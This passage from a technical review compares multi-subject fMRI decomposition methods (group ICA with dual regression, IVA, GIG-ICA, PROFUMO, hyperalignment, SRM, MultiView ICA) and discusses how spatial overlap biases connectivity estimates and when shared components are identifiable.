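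Group ICA did well with one displaced network, even when the network's positions in the first and fifth subjects were two and a half blob widths apart. The group map blurs all five positions together, but as long as no other network overlaps the blurred area, the first step of dual regression still gives each subject's correct time course, and the second step locates the network in that subject.

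With two displaced networks, Michael and colleagues found that group ICA was accurate up to a point, after which the errors jumped. They attribute the jump to a loss of averaging power when maps no longer coincide. A more specific explanation is that the group-level PCA keeps six patterns, and the four networks that stay in place take up four of them. That leaves two for the ten individual versions of the displaced networks, and nothing guarantees that each network gets one.

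Suppose all maps have equal strength, the time courses are uncorrelated, and a displaced network overlaps only between neighbouring subjects in the sequence of five. If the overlap, measured as a correlation, is $r$, the two strongest patterns PCA can form from that network's five versions have variances proportional to $1 + 1.73r$ and $1 + r$. With an overlap of 0.5 for network A and 0.2 for network B, the values are:

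| | Strongest pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Network B | 1.35 | 1.20 |

Both group maps show network A, so network B has none. Dual regression then produces two time courses that both follow network A. Only the small difference between them can account for network B's signal, so both resulting maps will look like network B.

Something close to this happened in the simulation. The time course that group ICA assigned to the fifth network followed the true time course of the first. The map it assigned to the first network contained a prominent copy of the fifth, and in the third subject the first network was hardly visible. A researcher would have seen two plausible components, one with the wrong map and the other with the wrong time course.

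The same explanation fits the test with too many components. When Michael and colleagues requested nine components for six networks, group ICA split the shifted network. The time courses of the three extra components correlated with that network's true time course at 0.999, 0.76 and 0.34. IVA, which has no group-level PCA, produced extra components that looked like noise, with correlations of about 0.1 or less.

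A larger simulation had 20 subjects and 15 networks, all of which varied. The methods performed similarly up to shifts of four voxels either way, rotations of 20 degrees and sizes between 0.6 and 1.4 times the original. Beyond that, group ICA's errors rose quickly and its maps became composites of several true ones. Even at the moderate level of variation where the methods had performed similarly, requesting 25, 30 or 35 components raised group ICA's mean map error to 0.42, 0.52 and 0.57 respectively, while IVA's error stayed about the same. This matters in practice because nobody knows the right number of components for a real brain.

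### Missing networks and overlapping networks

Michael and colleagues also removed one network from one subject. Group ICA's maps were still close to the truth, but in that subject the time course for the missing network had errors of 0.2 to 0.8. When only one subject had the network, false time courses for it appeared in some of the others. Dual regression fits a time course to every group map in every subject, so it returns one even where the network is absent. IVA's errors stayed below 0.06 when one subject lacked the network, and it remained accurate when only one subject had it. A similar case arises for crosscoders when one model has a feature that the other lacks, and researchers have built toy models with known features to study it.

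IVA had no such advantage when two networks overlapped. In one subject, a shifted network partly covered another, so their true maps had a correlation of 0.13. Their true time courses were uncorrelated.

| | Correlation of maps | Correlation of time courses |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.13 | −0.002 |
| Group ICA | −0.003 | 0.20 |
| IVA | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Both methods removed most of the correlation between the maps by giving one map negative weights where the networks overlapped, which created a false correlation between the time courses. Keeping each subject's data separate does not help, because the error comes from requiring the maps to be independent when the true maps are not.

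### GIG-ICA and the value of a group map

Group-information-guided ICA (GIG-ICA) starts with ordinary group ICA but replaces the back-reconstruction step. For each group map $g_n$, it looks for a weighted combination of the rows of a subject's reduced scan, $y = w^\top Y_k$, with two aims:

$$\text{make } J(y) = H(y_{\text{Gauss}}) - H(y) \text{ large} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{make } \mathrm{corr}(y, g_n) \text{ large}$$

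GIG-ICA measures independence by negentropy, $J$, which is the gap between the entropy of $y$ and that of a Gaussian with the same variance. If the algorithm maximized only independence, it could return any of the subject's components, in any order. If it maximized only similarity to the group map, it would return whatever came closest to that map, even a mixture of networks. With both aims, it uses the group map to select the component and the subject's own data to determine the component's shape.

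Du, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of IVA and GIG-ICA in Brain Functional Network Estimation*, simulated ten subjects with eight networks that differed only moderately between people. GIG-ICA's maps were more accurate than IVA's at almost every noise level and in scans as short as 40 images. GIG-ICA also performed better when half of the subjects lacked one network. When six components were requested instead of eight, IVA's accuracy dropped sharply and GIG-ICA's only slightly.

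In another test, every subject had seven common networks and one that nobody else had. GIG-ICA was significantly more accurate for four of the seven common maps, and IVA for the unique one. GIG-ICA guides each estimate with a group map, so it is at a disadvantage when no group map can represent the component. Du and colleagues therefore recommend GIG-ICA for networks that are consistent across people and IVA for those that vary a lot, for example in patients with brain tumours.

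This agrees with the earlier simulations, where plain group ICA gave slightly cleaner maps than IVA when people were similar. Averaging across people reduces noise, which is useful if the group map is nearly right for everyone. Michael and colleagues suggest running ICA separately on a few subjects first to see how much their maps differ.

### From simulated to real scans

SimTB is built on the same assumptions as the methods it tests. It generates data as a product of maps and time courses, as ICA assumes, and each network has a single time course. Michael and colleagues also kept the time courses within a subject almost uncorrelated and left out head movement. Their results show how each method performs when its model is broadly right, but real scans may cause errors that don't appear in these simulations. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of spatial variation in real data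 is uncertain, so it is hard to know which simulated condition is realistic.

On real scans, the results again depend on the goal. Du and colleagues analysed data from 25 healthy people, each scanned three times, and found that GIG-ICA's networks were on average more consistent from scan to scan. This doesn't show that the networks were more accurate, because a poor group map may distort a person's networks in much the same way at every scan.

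Jing, Wang and colleagues, in *Capturing Individual Variability in Spatial and Temporal Properties of Resting-State fMRI*, tried to distinguish 53 people with mild cognitive impairment from 100 healthy people. Using the sensorimotor network, they classified 77.8 percent correctly with IVA, 71.9 percent with GIG-ICA and 70.6 percent with group ICA. For the default mode network, the figures were 75.8, 75.2 and 71.9 percent. These differences are small. On the default mode network, IVA classified only one more person correctly than GIG-ICA, out of 153. Labeling everyone healthy would be correct 65.4 percent of the time.

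### IVA with templates

IVA's running time rises quickly with the size of the group. With 25 subjects and 25 components, Michael and colleagues found that IVA took more than 16 minutes and group ICA took less than one. IVA also has more parameters to estimate. For each component, its Gaussian version has a covariance matrix between the $K$ subjects with $K(K+1)/2$ distinct entries, or 15 for five subjects and 4,851 for 98.

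Vu and colleagues address this by adding reference maps. Earlier versions of constrained IVA required each subject's map to reach a minimum similarity to its reference, but the right minimum is hard to choose. If it is too low, the algorithm may settle on a different component, and if it is too high, the algorithm can become unpredictable. One of Vu and colleagues' methods adjusts the minimum for each subject as it runs. The other has no minimum and adds a term to the objective function, based on how similar each reference is to its own component and to the others. They applied both methods to data from 98 people, the most analysed with this kind of IVA until then, and report better separation than without references. *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (2026) has since used the method without a minimum on data from 250 people, with 53 standard network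 maps as references.

Other recent work changes the model itself. *Fusion of Multi-Task fMRI Data* uses a transposed form of IVA whose samples are subjects instead of voxels. There are far fewer subjects than voxels, so the estimates are less stable, and constraints based on behavioural measures help to compensate. In *Beyond Tensor Probabilistic Independent Component Analysis*, Kofidis (2026) proposes but has not yet tested a combination of IVA and tensor decomposition, which treats time, space and subjects as three axes of one array.

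Reference maps make IVA much more like GIG-ICA, since both now look for independent components in each subject's own data while favouring maps that resemble a template. They probably also reintroduce some of dual regression's dependence on the template. A network that only one person has will not be among the 53 standard maps, so IVA has to find it without a reference.

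## Differences of shape mistaken for differences of connectivity

Many researchers use group ICA more to measure how strongly a person's networks are connected than to map them. They correlate every pair of time courses from the first step of dual regression. The resulting table, or network matrix, is a standard measure of functional connectivity. Researchers use it to compare patients with healthy people or to predict traits such as intelligence. Here, *coupling* means the correlation between two components' time courses, and *overlap* means the correlation between their maps.

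Strong coupling between two networks is supposed to mean that they tend to be active together. But as the four-voxel example showed, two networks can appear coupled when they are not, because one of them is in an unusual place. *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions* (Bijsterbosch, Woolrich and colleagues, 2018) estimated the size of this effect in about 820 people from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection with almost an hour of resting scans per person. It found that the shape and position of brain regions explained up to 62 percent of the variation between people in estimated connectivity.

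### Where the 62 percent comes from

Nobody can change a person's maps while leaving the coupling alone, so Bijsterbosch and colleagues made artificial scans in which people differed only in their maps. They used PROFUMO, a Bayesian method that estimates maps and coupling separately, to split each real scan into maps, time courses and amplitudes (the overall strength of each component). They then kept each person's own maps, gave everyone the group's average coupling and amplitudes, multiplied the parts back together and added noise. If dual regression separated maps from coupling perfectly, it would give everyone the same network matrix, apart from noise.

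Instead, the matrices differed in much the same way as the real ones. The researchers calculated how similar the network matrices were for each of roughly 335,000 pairs of people, then correlated the similarities in the artificial scans with those in the real scans. The highest correlation among the methods they tried was 0.79 (r² = 0.62).

Other settings gave lower figures. With 200 group ICA components, which an earlier study of the project's data had used, the results were:

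| What differed between people in the artificial scans | Correlation with the real pattern | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Amplitudes only | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Maps only | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Maps and amplitudes | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Coupling only | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Here coupling alone reproduced more of the real pattern than maps alone, so network matrices do contain information about coupling. The percentages need not add up to 100, because people with similar maps may also have similar coupling. If PROFUMO put some true coupling into the maps, the figures for maps are too high.

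A network's map shows how strong each region is as well as the network's shape. Bijsterbosch and colleagues removed differences in strength by replacing every weight with 1, 0 or −1, and differences in size by giving all maps the same number of non-zero weights. The maps still strongly affected the network matrices, which suggests that shape and position matter more than size or local strength.

The researchers also ran a test on real scans. They combined people's brain activity during various tasks into 15 maps, and made a group version and a personal version showing where each individual's regions actually were. They then ran dual regression on the resting scans with both versions. Network matrices from the personal maps predicted behaviour and lifestyle considerably worse than those from the group maps, as one would expect if part of the predictive information came from the mismatch between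 the group maps and the individual.

### Misalignment or overlap

In 2018, Bijsterbosch and colleagues suspected that registration was the cause, because even good registration does not line up everyone's functional regions exactly. They changed their minds a year later. In *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions revisited*, Bijsterbosch, Beckmann and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on three versions of the same scans. One version was registered using several features, including brain function, another using only the folds of the cortex, and the third using conventional registration of the whole brain volume.

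For each of 22 people, they compared the dual regression maps with maps from ICA on that person's scan alone. The group maps came from scans with the best registration, so they fitted the other versions less well. Dual regression was still about as accurate with fold-based registration as with the best registration (a non-significant difference of 0.013 in transformed correlation). It was clearly worse with volume-based registration, by 0.242. Modest misalignment therefore seems unlikely to explain the 2018 result, which came from scans with the best registration, but it may still matter in the many studies that use volume-based registration.

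ICA on one person's scan also looks for independent maps, so if networks truly overlap, both sets of maps could be wrong in the same way, and this test would not detect the error.

The 2019 paper favours overlap as the explanation. The researchers ran group ICA with 50 components on 1,004 people, followed by dual regression, and calculated the coupling and overlap for all 1,225 pairs of components in each person. Coupling and overlap were negatively correlated, so maps that overlapped less appeared to be more strongly coupled. One would expect networks that share territory to be more connected, if anything.

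### How overlap turns into coupling

The explanation starts from the ambiguity of matrix factorisation: $AS$ and $(AM)(M^{-1}S)$ describe a scan equally well. Bijsterbosch and colleagues write $M$ as a rotation $Q$, whose inverse is its transpose, so that

$$X = AS = (AQ)(Q^\top S)$$

Spatial ICA decomposes the data into maps that are uncorrelated with each other. If the true maps overlap, their covariance can only appear in the time courses.

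A case with two components shows how much moves. Suppose both maps have unit variance and an overlap of $\rho$, and both time courses have unit variance and a coupling of $\tau$. A pure rotation is too restrictive here, since it could only make the maps uncorrelated by replacing them with their sum and difference. ICA also rescales, so $M$ can stretch as well as rotate. The matrix that makes the maps uncorrelated while changing them least is the symmetric square root of their covariance matrix:

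$$M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The maps $M^{-1}S$ are now uncorrelated, and the covariance matrix of the time courses $AM$ is

$$M \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tau \\ \tau & 1 \end{pmatrix} M = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\rho\tau & \rho+\tau \\ \rho+\tau & 1+\rho\tau \end{pmatrix}$$

The estimated coupling is therefore

$$\frac{\rho+\tau}{1+\rho\tau}$$

which for small values is simply the sum of the true coupling and the true overlap. Take two people whose networks both have a coupling of 0.2. If the networks do not overlap in the first person, the estimate is 0.2. If they have an overlap of 0.3 in the second person, it is 0.47. A researcher would conclude that the second person's networks are more strongly connected, when they only share more territory.

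The second step of dual regression affects the maps. It multiplies by the inverse of the time courses' covariance matrix. For two time courses with unit variance and a correlation of $c$, this inverse is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -c \\ -c & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each map therefore loses $c$ times the pattern of voxels that follow the other time course. When overlap has inflated $c$, the subtraction is too large and the maps appear to overlap less than they do. Estimated coupling therefore rises as apparent overlap falls, which fits the negative correlation in the 1,004 people.

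However, the negative correlation doesn't prove that the networks overlap. In any regression on two positively correlated variables, the errors in their weights are negatively correlated, so noise alone would produce some of the same pattern in people whose networks don't overlap.

A simulation without misalignment supports the explanation more directly. Bijsterbosch and colleagues simulated 50 subjects, each with two networks that shared a quarter of their voxels and had correlated time courses. Group ICA with dual regression overestimated the networks' coupling and underestimated their overlap. Each map and time course was still highly correlated with the true one, so checking the components one at a time would not have revealed these errors in the relations between them.

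It is harder to establish whether real networks overlap this much. The researchers compared two components that both group ICA and PROFUMO found. The corresponding maps were similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.80, but PROFUMO's two maps had an overlap of 0.46 and the ICA maps had none. Both methods found the most overlap around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. This is suggestive, but the methods make different assumptions and the true overlap is unknown.

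### A constraint on one factor moves differences into the other

The argument also applies outside brain imaging. When a method restricts one factor of a matrix, any real difference that the restriction rules out has to appear in the other factor, where researchers are likely to misread it. Spatial ICA restricts the maps, so overlap between networks looks like coupling between their time courses. Temporal ICA makes the time courses independent instead, so coupling looks like overlap. Atlases that assign every voxel to exactly one region also cannot represent overlap. Similarly, a crosscoder's joint code makes differences in when a feature is active appear in the decoder directions.

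This can bias comparisons between groups as well as individuals, if one group fits the restriction less well. *Individualized mapping of functional brain networks in older adulthood* (Hughes, Krendl and colleagues, 2026) compared 112 young adults with 77 older adults, whose networks varied more in shape and position. It measured segregation, which is high when regions connect strongly within networks and weakly between them. Segregation is lower in older people, which researchers treat as a sign of brain ageing. The age groups differed by 0.78 standard deviations when one group map was used for everybody, and by 0.68 with individual maps. The change is small and only just significant ($p = 0.043$), but it suggests that part of the apparent loss of segregation came from using a map that fits older people less well.

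### A corrected dual regression

Bijsterbosch and colleagues propose adding two steps to dual regression. The first two steps still produce each subject's maps. The third removes small weights from these maps. It models the distribution of weights in each map as a Gaussian background with a tail on either side, then sets every weight within two standard deviations of the background's mean to zero. The fourth regresses the scan on the cleaned maps to get new time courses, which researchers use to calculate the coupling.

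This works because many small weights tend to mask the overlap between independent maps. Two maps can share a strongly active region and still be uncorrelated if slightly negative weights elsewhere cancel that region's contribution to the correlation. Setting those weights to zero reveals the overlap, so the time courses no longer have to account for it.

In simulations of 30 subjects with 15 components, the researchers looked at 126 pairs of components whose maps truly overlapped. The corrected method gave the most accurate estimates of coupling for these pairs, ahead of standard dual regression and PROFUMO. PROFUMO gave the most accurate estimates of the maps and their overlap.

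On the real scans, the improvement was modest. Coupling and overlap shared 29.6 percent of their variance when estimated with standard dual regression, 26.8 percent with the corrected version and 24.5 percent with PROFUMO. Some of this shared variance may be genuine, so the ideal figure is not necessarily zero.

The correction also weakened the link between coupling and behaviour. The researchers used an axis running from high drug and alcohol use to high intelligence and life satisfaction. With standard dual regression, the behavioural pattern that coupling predicted correlated with this axis at 0.42. With the corrected version the correlation was 0.14, and it fell to 0.01 once the researchers removed everything that overlap could also explain. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour may therefore prefer the biased measure, but should not attribute its predictions to how strongly networks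 interact.

The correction does not explain one part of the 2018 result. Maps also influenced connectivity when researchers used atlases whose regions do not overlap and averaged the signal within each region, and the derivation for dual regression does not apply to that procedure. Bijsterbosch and colleagues suspected that overlap between networks was again responsible, because a region that contains parts of several networks will have a mixed time course, but they had not yet tested this.

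### Estimating the group and the individuals together

Even the corrected method starts from group maps that ICA has forced to be independent. PROFUMO, short for "probabilistic functional modes", drops this requirement and estimates the group's and the individuals' maps together. Harrison, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling subject variability in the spatial and temporal characteristics of functional modes*, describe the current form of the model. For scan $r$ of subject $k$, it is

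$$X_{kr} = A_{kr} H_{kr} S_k + E_{kr}$$

where $H_{kr}$ is a diagonal matrix of amplitudes and $E_{kr}$ is noise. Each person has one set of maps for all their scans, while the time courses and amplitudes can change from scan to scan.

With so much freedom, the model needs other assumptions to determine the components. It expresses them as priors, which are probability distributions for the unknown values:

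- **Maps.** A person's weight at a voxel is either signal or background noise. Signal weights vary around a group mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and noise weights vary around zero. The model learns $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and the probability of signal separately for every voxel and component. It also favours group maps in which most weights are zero.
- **Time courses.** Blood flow responds to neural activity slowly, so the model expects smooth time courses and treats rapid fluctuations as noise. Each person's coupling varies around a group pattern, which the model also learns.
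- **Amplitudes.** These vary around group averages, and the model learns which components tend to be strong in the same people.

None of these priors prevents maps from overlapping. The algorithm alternates between using the group's values to improve each person's estimates and using everyone's estimates to improve the group's values. In group ICA with dual regression, information flows only from the group to the individual.

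Harrison and colleagues tested PROFUMO on simulated scans of 40 people. The simulation had 15 components and included overlap, misalignment and coupling. PROFUMO recovered maps, amplitudes and coupling more accurately than standard or corrected dual regression. Dual regression's coupling estimates were still biased when it started from the true group maps, which a real study would not have. Correct group maps don't prevent this bias because an individual's networks can overlap more or less than the group's, as in the four-voxel example. PROFUMO's advantage shrank when the simulated scans contained artefacts, and they strongly recommend removing artefacts before running it.

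In data from about 1,000 people in the Human Connectome Project, PROFUMO and dual regression found similar group maps, but PROFUMO estimated much weaker coupling. Dual regression's coupling predicted behaviour better than PROFUMO's, but it also predicted anatomical measures such as the size and thickness of cortical areas. This fits the idea that dual regression mixes spatial differences into its estimates of coupling.

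Weaker predictions could also mean that PROFUMO had discarded real information about coupling. To check this, the researchers used their scans of 14 people in five conditions, including rest, finger tapping and watching a visual stimulus. A person's anatomy stays the same across conditions, so differences between them should mostly reflect changes in activity. With dual regression, network matrices from the same person resembled one another whatever the person was doing. With PROFUMO, matrices from the same condition were somewhat more alike, even across people. PROFUMO's matrices also made a classifier significantly more accurate at identifying the condition for people outside its training data. This suggests that PROFUMO's coupling does contain information, but more about what people are doing than about who they are. The sample is small, however, and when the researchers tested individual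 connections, the two methods detected a similar number of changes.

The simulated scans, like SimTB's data, share the assumptions of the method they test, which the same research group developed. The test with five conditions is more convincing in this respect, because the researchers knew the right answer without relying on the model.

### Costs and the pull toward the group

PROFUMO's analysis of 1,000 people involved about 25 billion parameters, took 110 hours on 18 processor cores and needed 350 gigabytes of memory. *Hierarchical modelling of functional brain networks in population and individuals* (Farahibozorg, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computing resources needed by a factor of up to 100 by updating the model on small random batches of people. It applied this version to 4,999 people from UK Biobank, and *Multiscale modes of functional brain connectivity* has since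 used it too.

A more fundamental concern is that the priors pull individuals toward the group. In a simplified version of the model with only the signal part, suppose a person's own scan suggests a weight of $x$ at some voxel, with error variance $e^2$. The best estimate is then a weighted average of $x$ and the group mean:

$$\frac{\sigma^2 x + e^2 \mu}{\sigma^2 + e^2}$$

Suppose the group mean is 1 but this person's network does not include the voxel, so that $x = 0$. If people typically differ by as much as the measurement error ($\sigma^2 = e^2$), the estimate is 0.5. With four times as much data, which cuts $e^2$ to a quarter, it drops to 0.2. But if nearly everyone else is alike at this voxel and $\sigma^2$ is only a ninth of $e^2$, the estimate is 0.9, and the person looks almost normal. The estimate is therefore pulled most strongly toward the group mean where a deviation would be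 most unusual. The full model can reduce this effect by classifying the weight as noise, although it is less likely to do so where almost everyone has signal.

PROFUMO's maps were more alike across people than those of dual regression, so Harrison and colleagues tested whether the priors had erased individual differences. PROFUMO's maps showed higher heritability, meaning that identical twins stood out more from fraternal twins, which would not happen if the priors had only made everyone more similar. For 42 people who were scanned again, PROFUMO's maps also distinguished the same person from other people more clearly than dual regression's did. The priors evidently preserve many individual differences. But both tests average over many people, so they could miss the loss of a feature that only one person has.

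Farahibozorg and colleagues note that the original algorithm tends to settle on solutions where individuals are close to the group average, because it updates everyone in line with the group at every step. They expect random batches to make this less likely. They also report that PROFUMO sometimes returns an empty map for a person when the scan contains too little evidence for a component, so an empty map does not necessarily mean that the network is absent.

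PROFUMO would also probably miss a network that only a few people have. When Harrison and colleagues requested 50 components from the 1,000 people, PROFUMO found 36 that were not noise, compared with 48 for ICA. Their explanation is that a component has to be detectable in most individuals before it can appear in the group model.

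## Subjects watching the same film: when shared components are uniquely determined

Hyperalignment, the shared response model (SRM), MultiView ICA and Shared ICA all rely on the common timing of a film. They estimate one set of time courses for everybody and a separate set of maps for each person:

$$X_k \approx A S_k$$

The displaced network in the four-voxel example would not be a problem here, because $S_k$ can place it anywhere. It is less clear whether the components are identifiable.

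### Hyperalignment

An fMRI image with $V$ voxels is a point in a space with $V$ dimensions, and a film moves each viewer's brain along a path through that space. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A common, high-dimensional model of the representational space*, proposed rotating everyone's path until the paths coincide as closely as possible. This is hyperalignment. It looks for a rotation $R_k$ for each person that minimises

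$$\sum_k \| X_k R_k - M \|^2 \qquad \text{with } R_k^\top R_k = I$$

where $M$ is the average of the rotated scans and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each column of $X_k R_k$ is a weighted mixture of that person's voxels. Hyperalignment has no explicit model of noise. It treats every deviation from the average as error and gives all errors the same weight.

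For two people, the best rotation of the first scan onto the second is $U W^\top$, where $U \Lambda W^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X_1^\top X_2$. Larger groups need several rounds. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes the usual procedure, which starts with an arbitrary person's scan as the reference. It rotates a second person's scan onto the first, averages the two, rotates a third person's scan onto the average, and so on. It then goes through everyone again, using the resulting template as the reference.

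Rotation preserves the distance between any two images, so two scenes that produced similar activity before alignment still do so afterwards. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) treats these distances as the information that brains share, and the exact position of the activity as secondary. When a classifier had to recognise a short film segment from other people's responses, hyperalignment raised its average accuracy from 1.0 to 13.7 percent, where guessing would give less than 0.1 percent.

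However, the distances do not determine the axes. Multiplying every $R_k$ by the same additional rotation rotates the average along with the individual scans and leaves the fit unchanged. Haxby and colleagues accept this and state that the axes of the common space can be "arbitrarily rotated". Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, point out that the step-by-step procedure is also problematic because its result depends on the order in which people enter, and ten people can enter in 3,628,800 different orders.

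Andreella and colleagues make the solution unique by adding a prior that favours rotations combining nearby voxels. The resulting images are easier to relate to anatomy. But when several rotations fit the film responses equally well, the prior determines which one is selected, so a unique solution is not evidence that the brain is organised along those axes.

### The shared response model

Hyperalignment in its original form has as many components as voxels, and many of them may contain little but noise. In 2015, Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, introduced a version with a much smaller number of components, $C$. In its simplest form, SRM minimises

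$$\sum_k \| X_k - A S_k \|^2 \qquad \text{with } S_k S_k^\top = I$$

Under the constraint, each person's maps have length one and are orthogonal to one another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) note in *A Searchlight Factor Model Approach for Locating Shared Information in Multi-Subject fMRI* that this is the same as hyperalignment if $C$ equals the number of voxels.

With fewer components, it matters which error the method minimises. SRM minimises the error in reconstructing the scans. A reduced version of hyperalignment would instead minimise the difference between the projected scans $X_k S_k^\top$ and their average. That difference could be small just because the maps contain almost no signal, which would make everyone's projections nearly zero. When Chen and colleagues tested both objectives by classifying the images people were looking at, accuracy with the second objective got worse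 as training progressed.

The full model is probabilistic. If $x_{kt}$ is person $k$'s image at time $t$, written as a row, and $a_t$ is the matching row of $A$, then

$$x_{kt} = a_t S_k + \mu_k + e_{kt}, \qquad a_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad e_{kt} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \rho_k^2 I)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the person's average image. The responses are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. The noise can be stronger in one person than in another, but within a person it has the same variance at every voxel and is uncorrelated between voxels. Chen and colleagues do not claim that real response patterns are orthogonal. They call the orthogonal maps a computational tool, which makes the calculation more robust.

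SRM assigns individual differences in location to the maps. Differences in how people respond over time cannot go into $A$, which is the same for everyone, so many of them end up in the error. Chen and colleagues used this in an experiment where 40 people listened to an ambiguous story, after each half of the group had received a context favouring a different interpretation. A classifier distinguished the two halves with 72 percent accuracy from the original scans. The researchers then used SRM to subtract what all 40 people had in common, and again to keep only what each half had in common. Accuracy rose to 82 percent, though neither step alone improved it.

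### A rotation that the data cannot detect

Take any SRM solution and any $C \times C$ rotation $Q$, so that $QQ^\top = I$. Replace the time courses $A$ with $AQ$ and every person's maps $S_k$ with $Q^\top S_k$. The reconstruction does not change, because

$$(AQ)(Q^\top S_k) = A S_k$$

The new maps also satisfy the constraint, because

$$(Q^\top S_k)(Q^\top S_k)^\top = Q^\top S_k S_k^\top Q = Q^\top Q = I$$

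In the probabilistic version, the covariance of the responses becomes $Q^\top \Sigma Q$, which is also a valid covariance matrix, and the noise is unaffected. The two solutions therefore give every possible scan the same probability, so more people or a longer film would not help tell them apart. Chen and colleagues mention this freedom in their original paper, and Richard and colleagues later formally proved that SRM is not identifiable.

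A small example shows what this does to interpretation. Suppose a film has four equally common kinds of scene. One component follows faces, with the value 1 when a face is on the screen and −1 when there is none. Another follows speech in the same way. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$:

| Scene | Faces | Speech | Rotated component 1 | Rotated component 2 |
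|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and speech | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Face only | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Speech only | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Two viewers have three voxels each. Their face responses are in different places, which the model allows, and the counter-rotation mixes each viewer's own maps:

| | Faces | Speech | Rotated map 1 | Rotated map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
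| Viewer 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Viewer 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71, −0.71) |

In a scene with a face but no speech, the rotated components have values of 0 and −1.41. Viewer 1's first voxel is −1.41 × −0.71 = 1 and the second is −1.41 × 0.71 = −1, the same values as in the original description. The two descriptions also match for every other scene and for both viewers.

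The interpretations, however, are quite different. Each active voxel in either brain follows faces or speech, but not both. A researcher who saw the first rotated component might still conclude that the brain has a network for watching people talk.

This does not matter for many purposes. The predicted scan $AS_k$ is the same under any rotation, and so are the distances between moments of the film. The result of the ambiguous-story experiment depends only on differences between predicted scans, so it does not depend on the axes. Chen and colleagues also learned maps from *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and used them to classify what people saw in a separate set of still images. A classifier trained on other people's data was slightly more accurate than one trained on the person's own. These results are good evidence that SRM aligns people well.

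The axes start to matter when researchers compare two analyses component by component. Chen and colleagues divided 16 viewers of an episode of *Sherlock* into two groups and learned a separate model for each. Before comparing the groups' responses, they had to find the rotation that best aligned one set of time courses with the other. Without it, component 7 in one group would have had no particular relation to component 7 in the other, even if both models had been perfect. After the rotation, with 50 components, the correlation between the groups was a third higher than with spatial smoothing.

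### Uncorrelated responses with different variances

One way to remove the freedom is to require uncorrelated time courses with different variances. With two components, let the variances be $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the covariance zero. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the covariance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v_2 - v_1)\sin 2\theta$$

If the variances differ, the covariance is zero only when $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and such a rotation only swaps the components or changes their signs. In the film example both variances are 1, so the covariance is zero for every angle. If the face component were twice as strong, its variance would be 4. A 45-degree rotation would then give a covariance of −1.5 and a correlation of −0.6, but the model requires the components to be uncorrelated.

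Richard and colleagues prove the general result by looking at the covariance between the scans of two people, $j$ and $k$. Their noise is independent, so it drops out, which leaves

$$S_j^\top \Sigma S_k$$

With orthonormal maps and a diagonal $\Sigma$, this is a singular value decomposition. If the diagonal values are all different, the decomposition is unique except for order and signs, and ranking the components by variance fixes the order. The argument applies only with at least two people.

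*Time-Resolved fMRI Shared Response Model using Gaussian Process Factor Analysis* (2020) says that restricting SRM to orthogonal maps makes its output unique, while Chen and colleagues say that the output is not unique. This disagreement may arise because orthogonal maps are not enough on their own, but any SRM solution can be rotated until its time courses are uncorrelated. If their variances differ, the rotated version is unique up to signs.

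A unique solution can still be wrong. In real films, faces and speech tend to occur together. Suppose their time courses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The only uncorrelated pair that SRM can then return is their sum and difference, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5. This is the 45-degree mixture from the table.

The solution can also be fragile. If the true variances are 1.1 and 1.0 and the true correlation is zero, a chance correlation of 0.05 in a finite scan rotates the axes by about 23 degrees. The unique axes are the ones with the largest variance, as in PCA, and there is no particular reason for faces or speech to lie along them.

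### Independent responses and MultiView ICA

The rotated components in the film example are uncorrelated but not independent, because the second is zero whenever the first is not. The original components are independent, so knowing that a face is on the screen doesn't help predict whether anyone is speaking. A method that looks for independence can therefore distinguish the two descriptions, even though their variances and correlations are identical.

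Zhang and colleagues tried an early combination of SRM and ICA, which kept the orthogonal maps. In small regions of the brain, it matched SRM's accuracy with fewer components. Richard and colleagues criticise its algorithm as heuristic, because it does not optimise any stated objective. Their own method, MultiView ICA, starts from the model

$$X_k = (A + N_k) S_k$$

The columns of $A$ are independent and non-Gaussian. The noise $N_k$ is Gaussian, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every component and person. The model adds it to the time courses rather than the voxels, so it can represent someone whose attention drifts or who responds more strongly than others to a scene. Each person's maps $S_k$ must form an invertible matrix but don't have to be orthogonal, and they can differ between people in any way.

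The theorem says that if two sets of parameters produce the same data under these assumptions, they have the same components up to order and scale, and the reordering and rescaling are the same for everyone. The proof has two parts:

1. For any one person, the columns of $A + N_k$ are independent and non-Gaussian, because adding Gaussian noise to a non-Gaussian signal does not make it Gaussian. The standard ICA theorem then determines that person's maps up to order and scale.
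2. Suppose the alternative solution used different orders or scales for two people. Subtracting one person's time courses from the other's would cancel the common signal in the original description, leaving only Gaussian noise. In the alternative description, some of the non-Gaussian signal would remain. The difference would have to be both Gaussian and non-Gaussian, which is impossible.

Because of the second part, components match across people automatically, which they do not in separate analyses.

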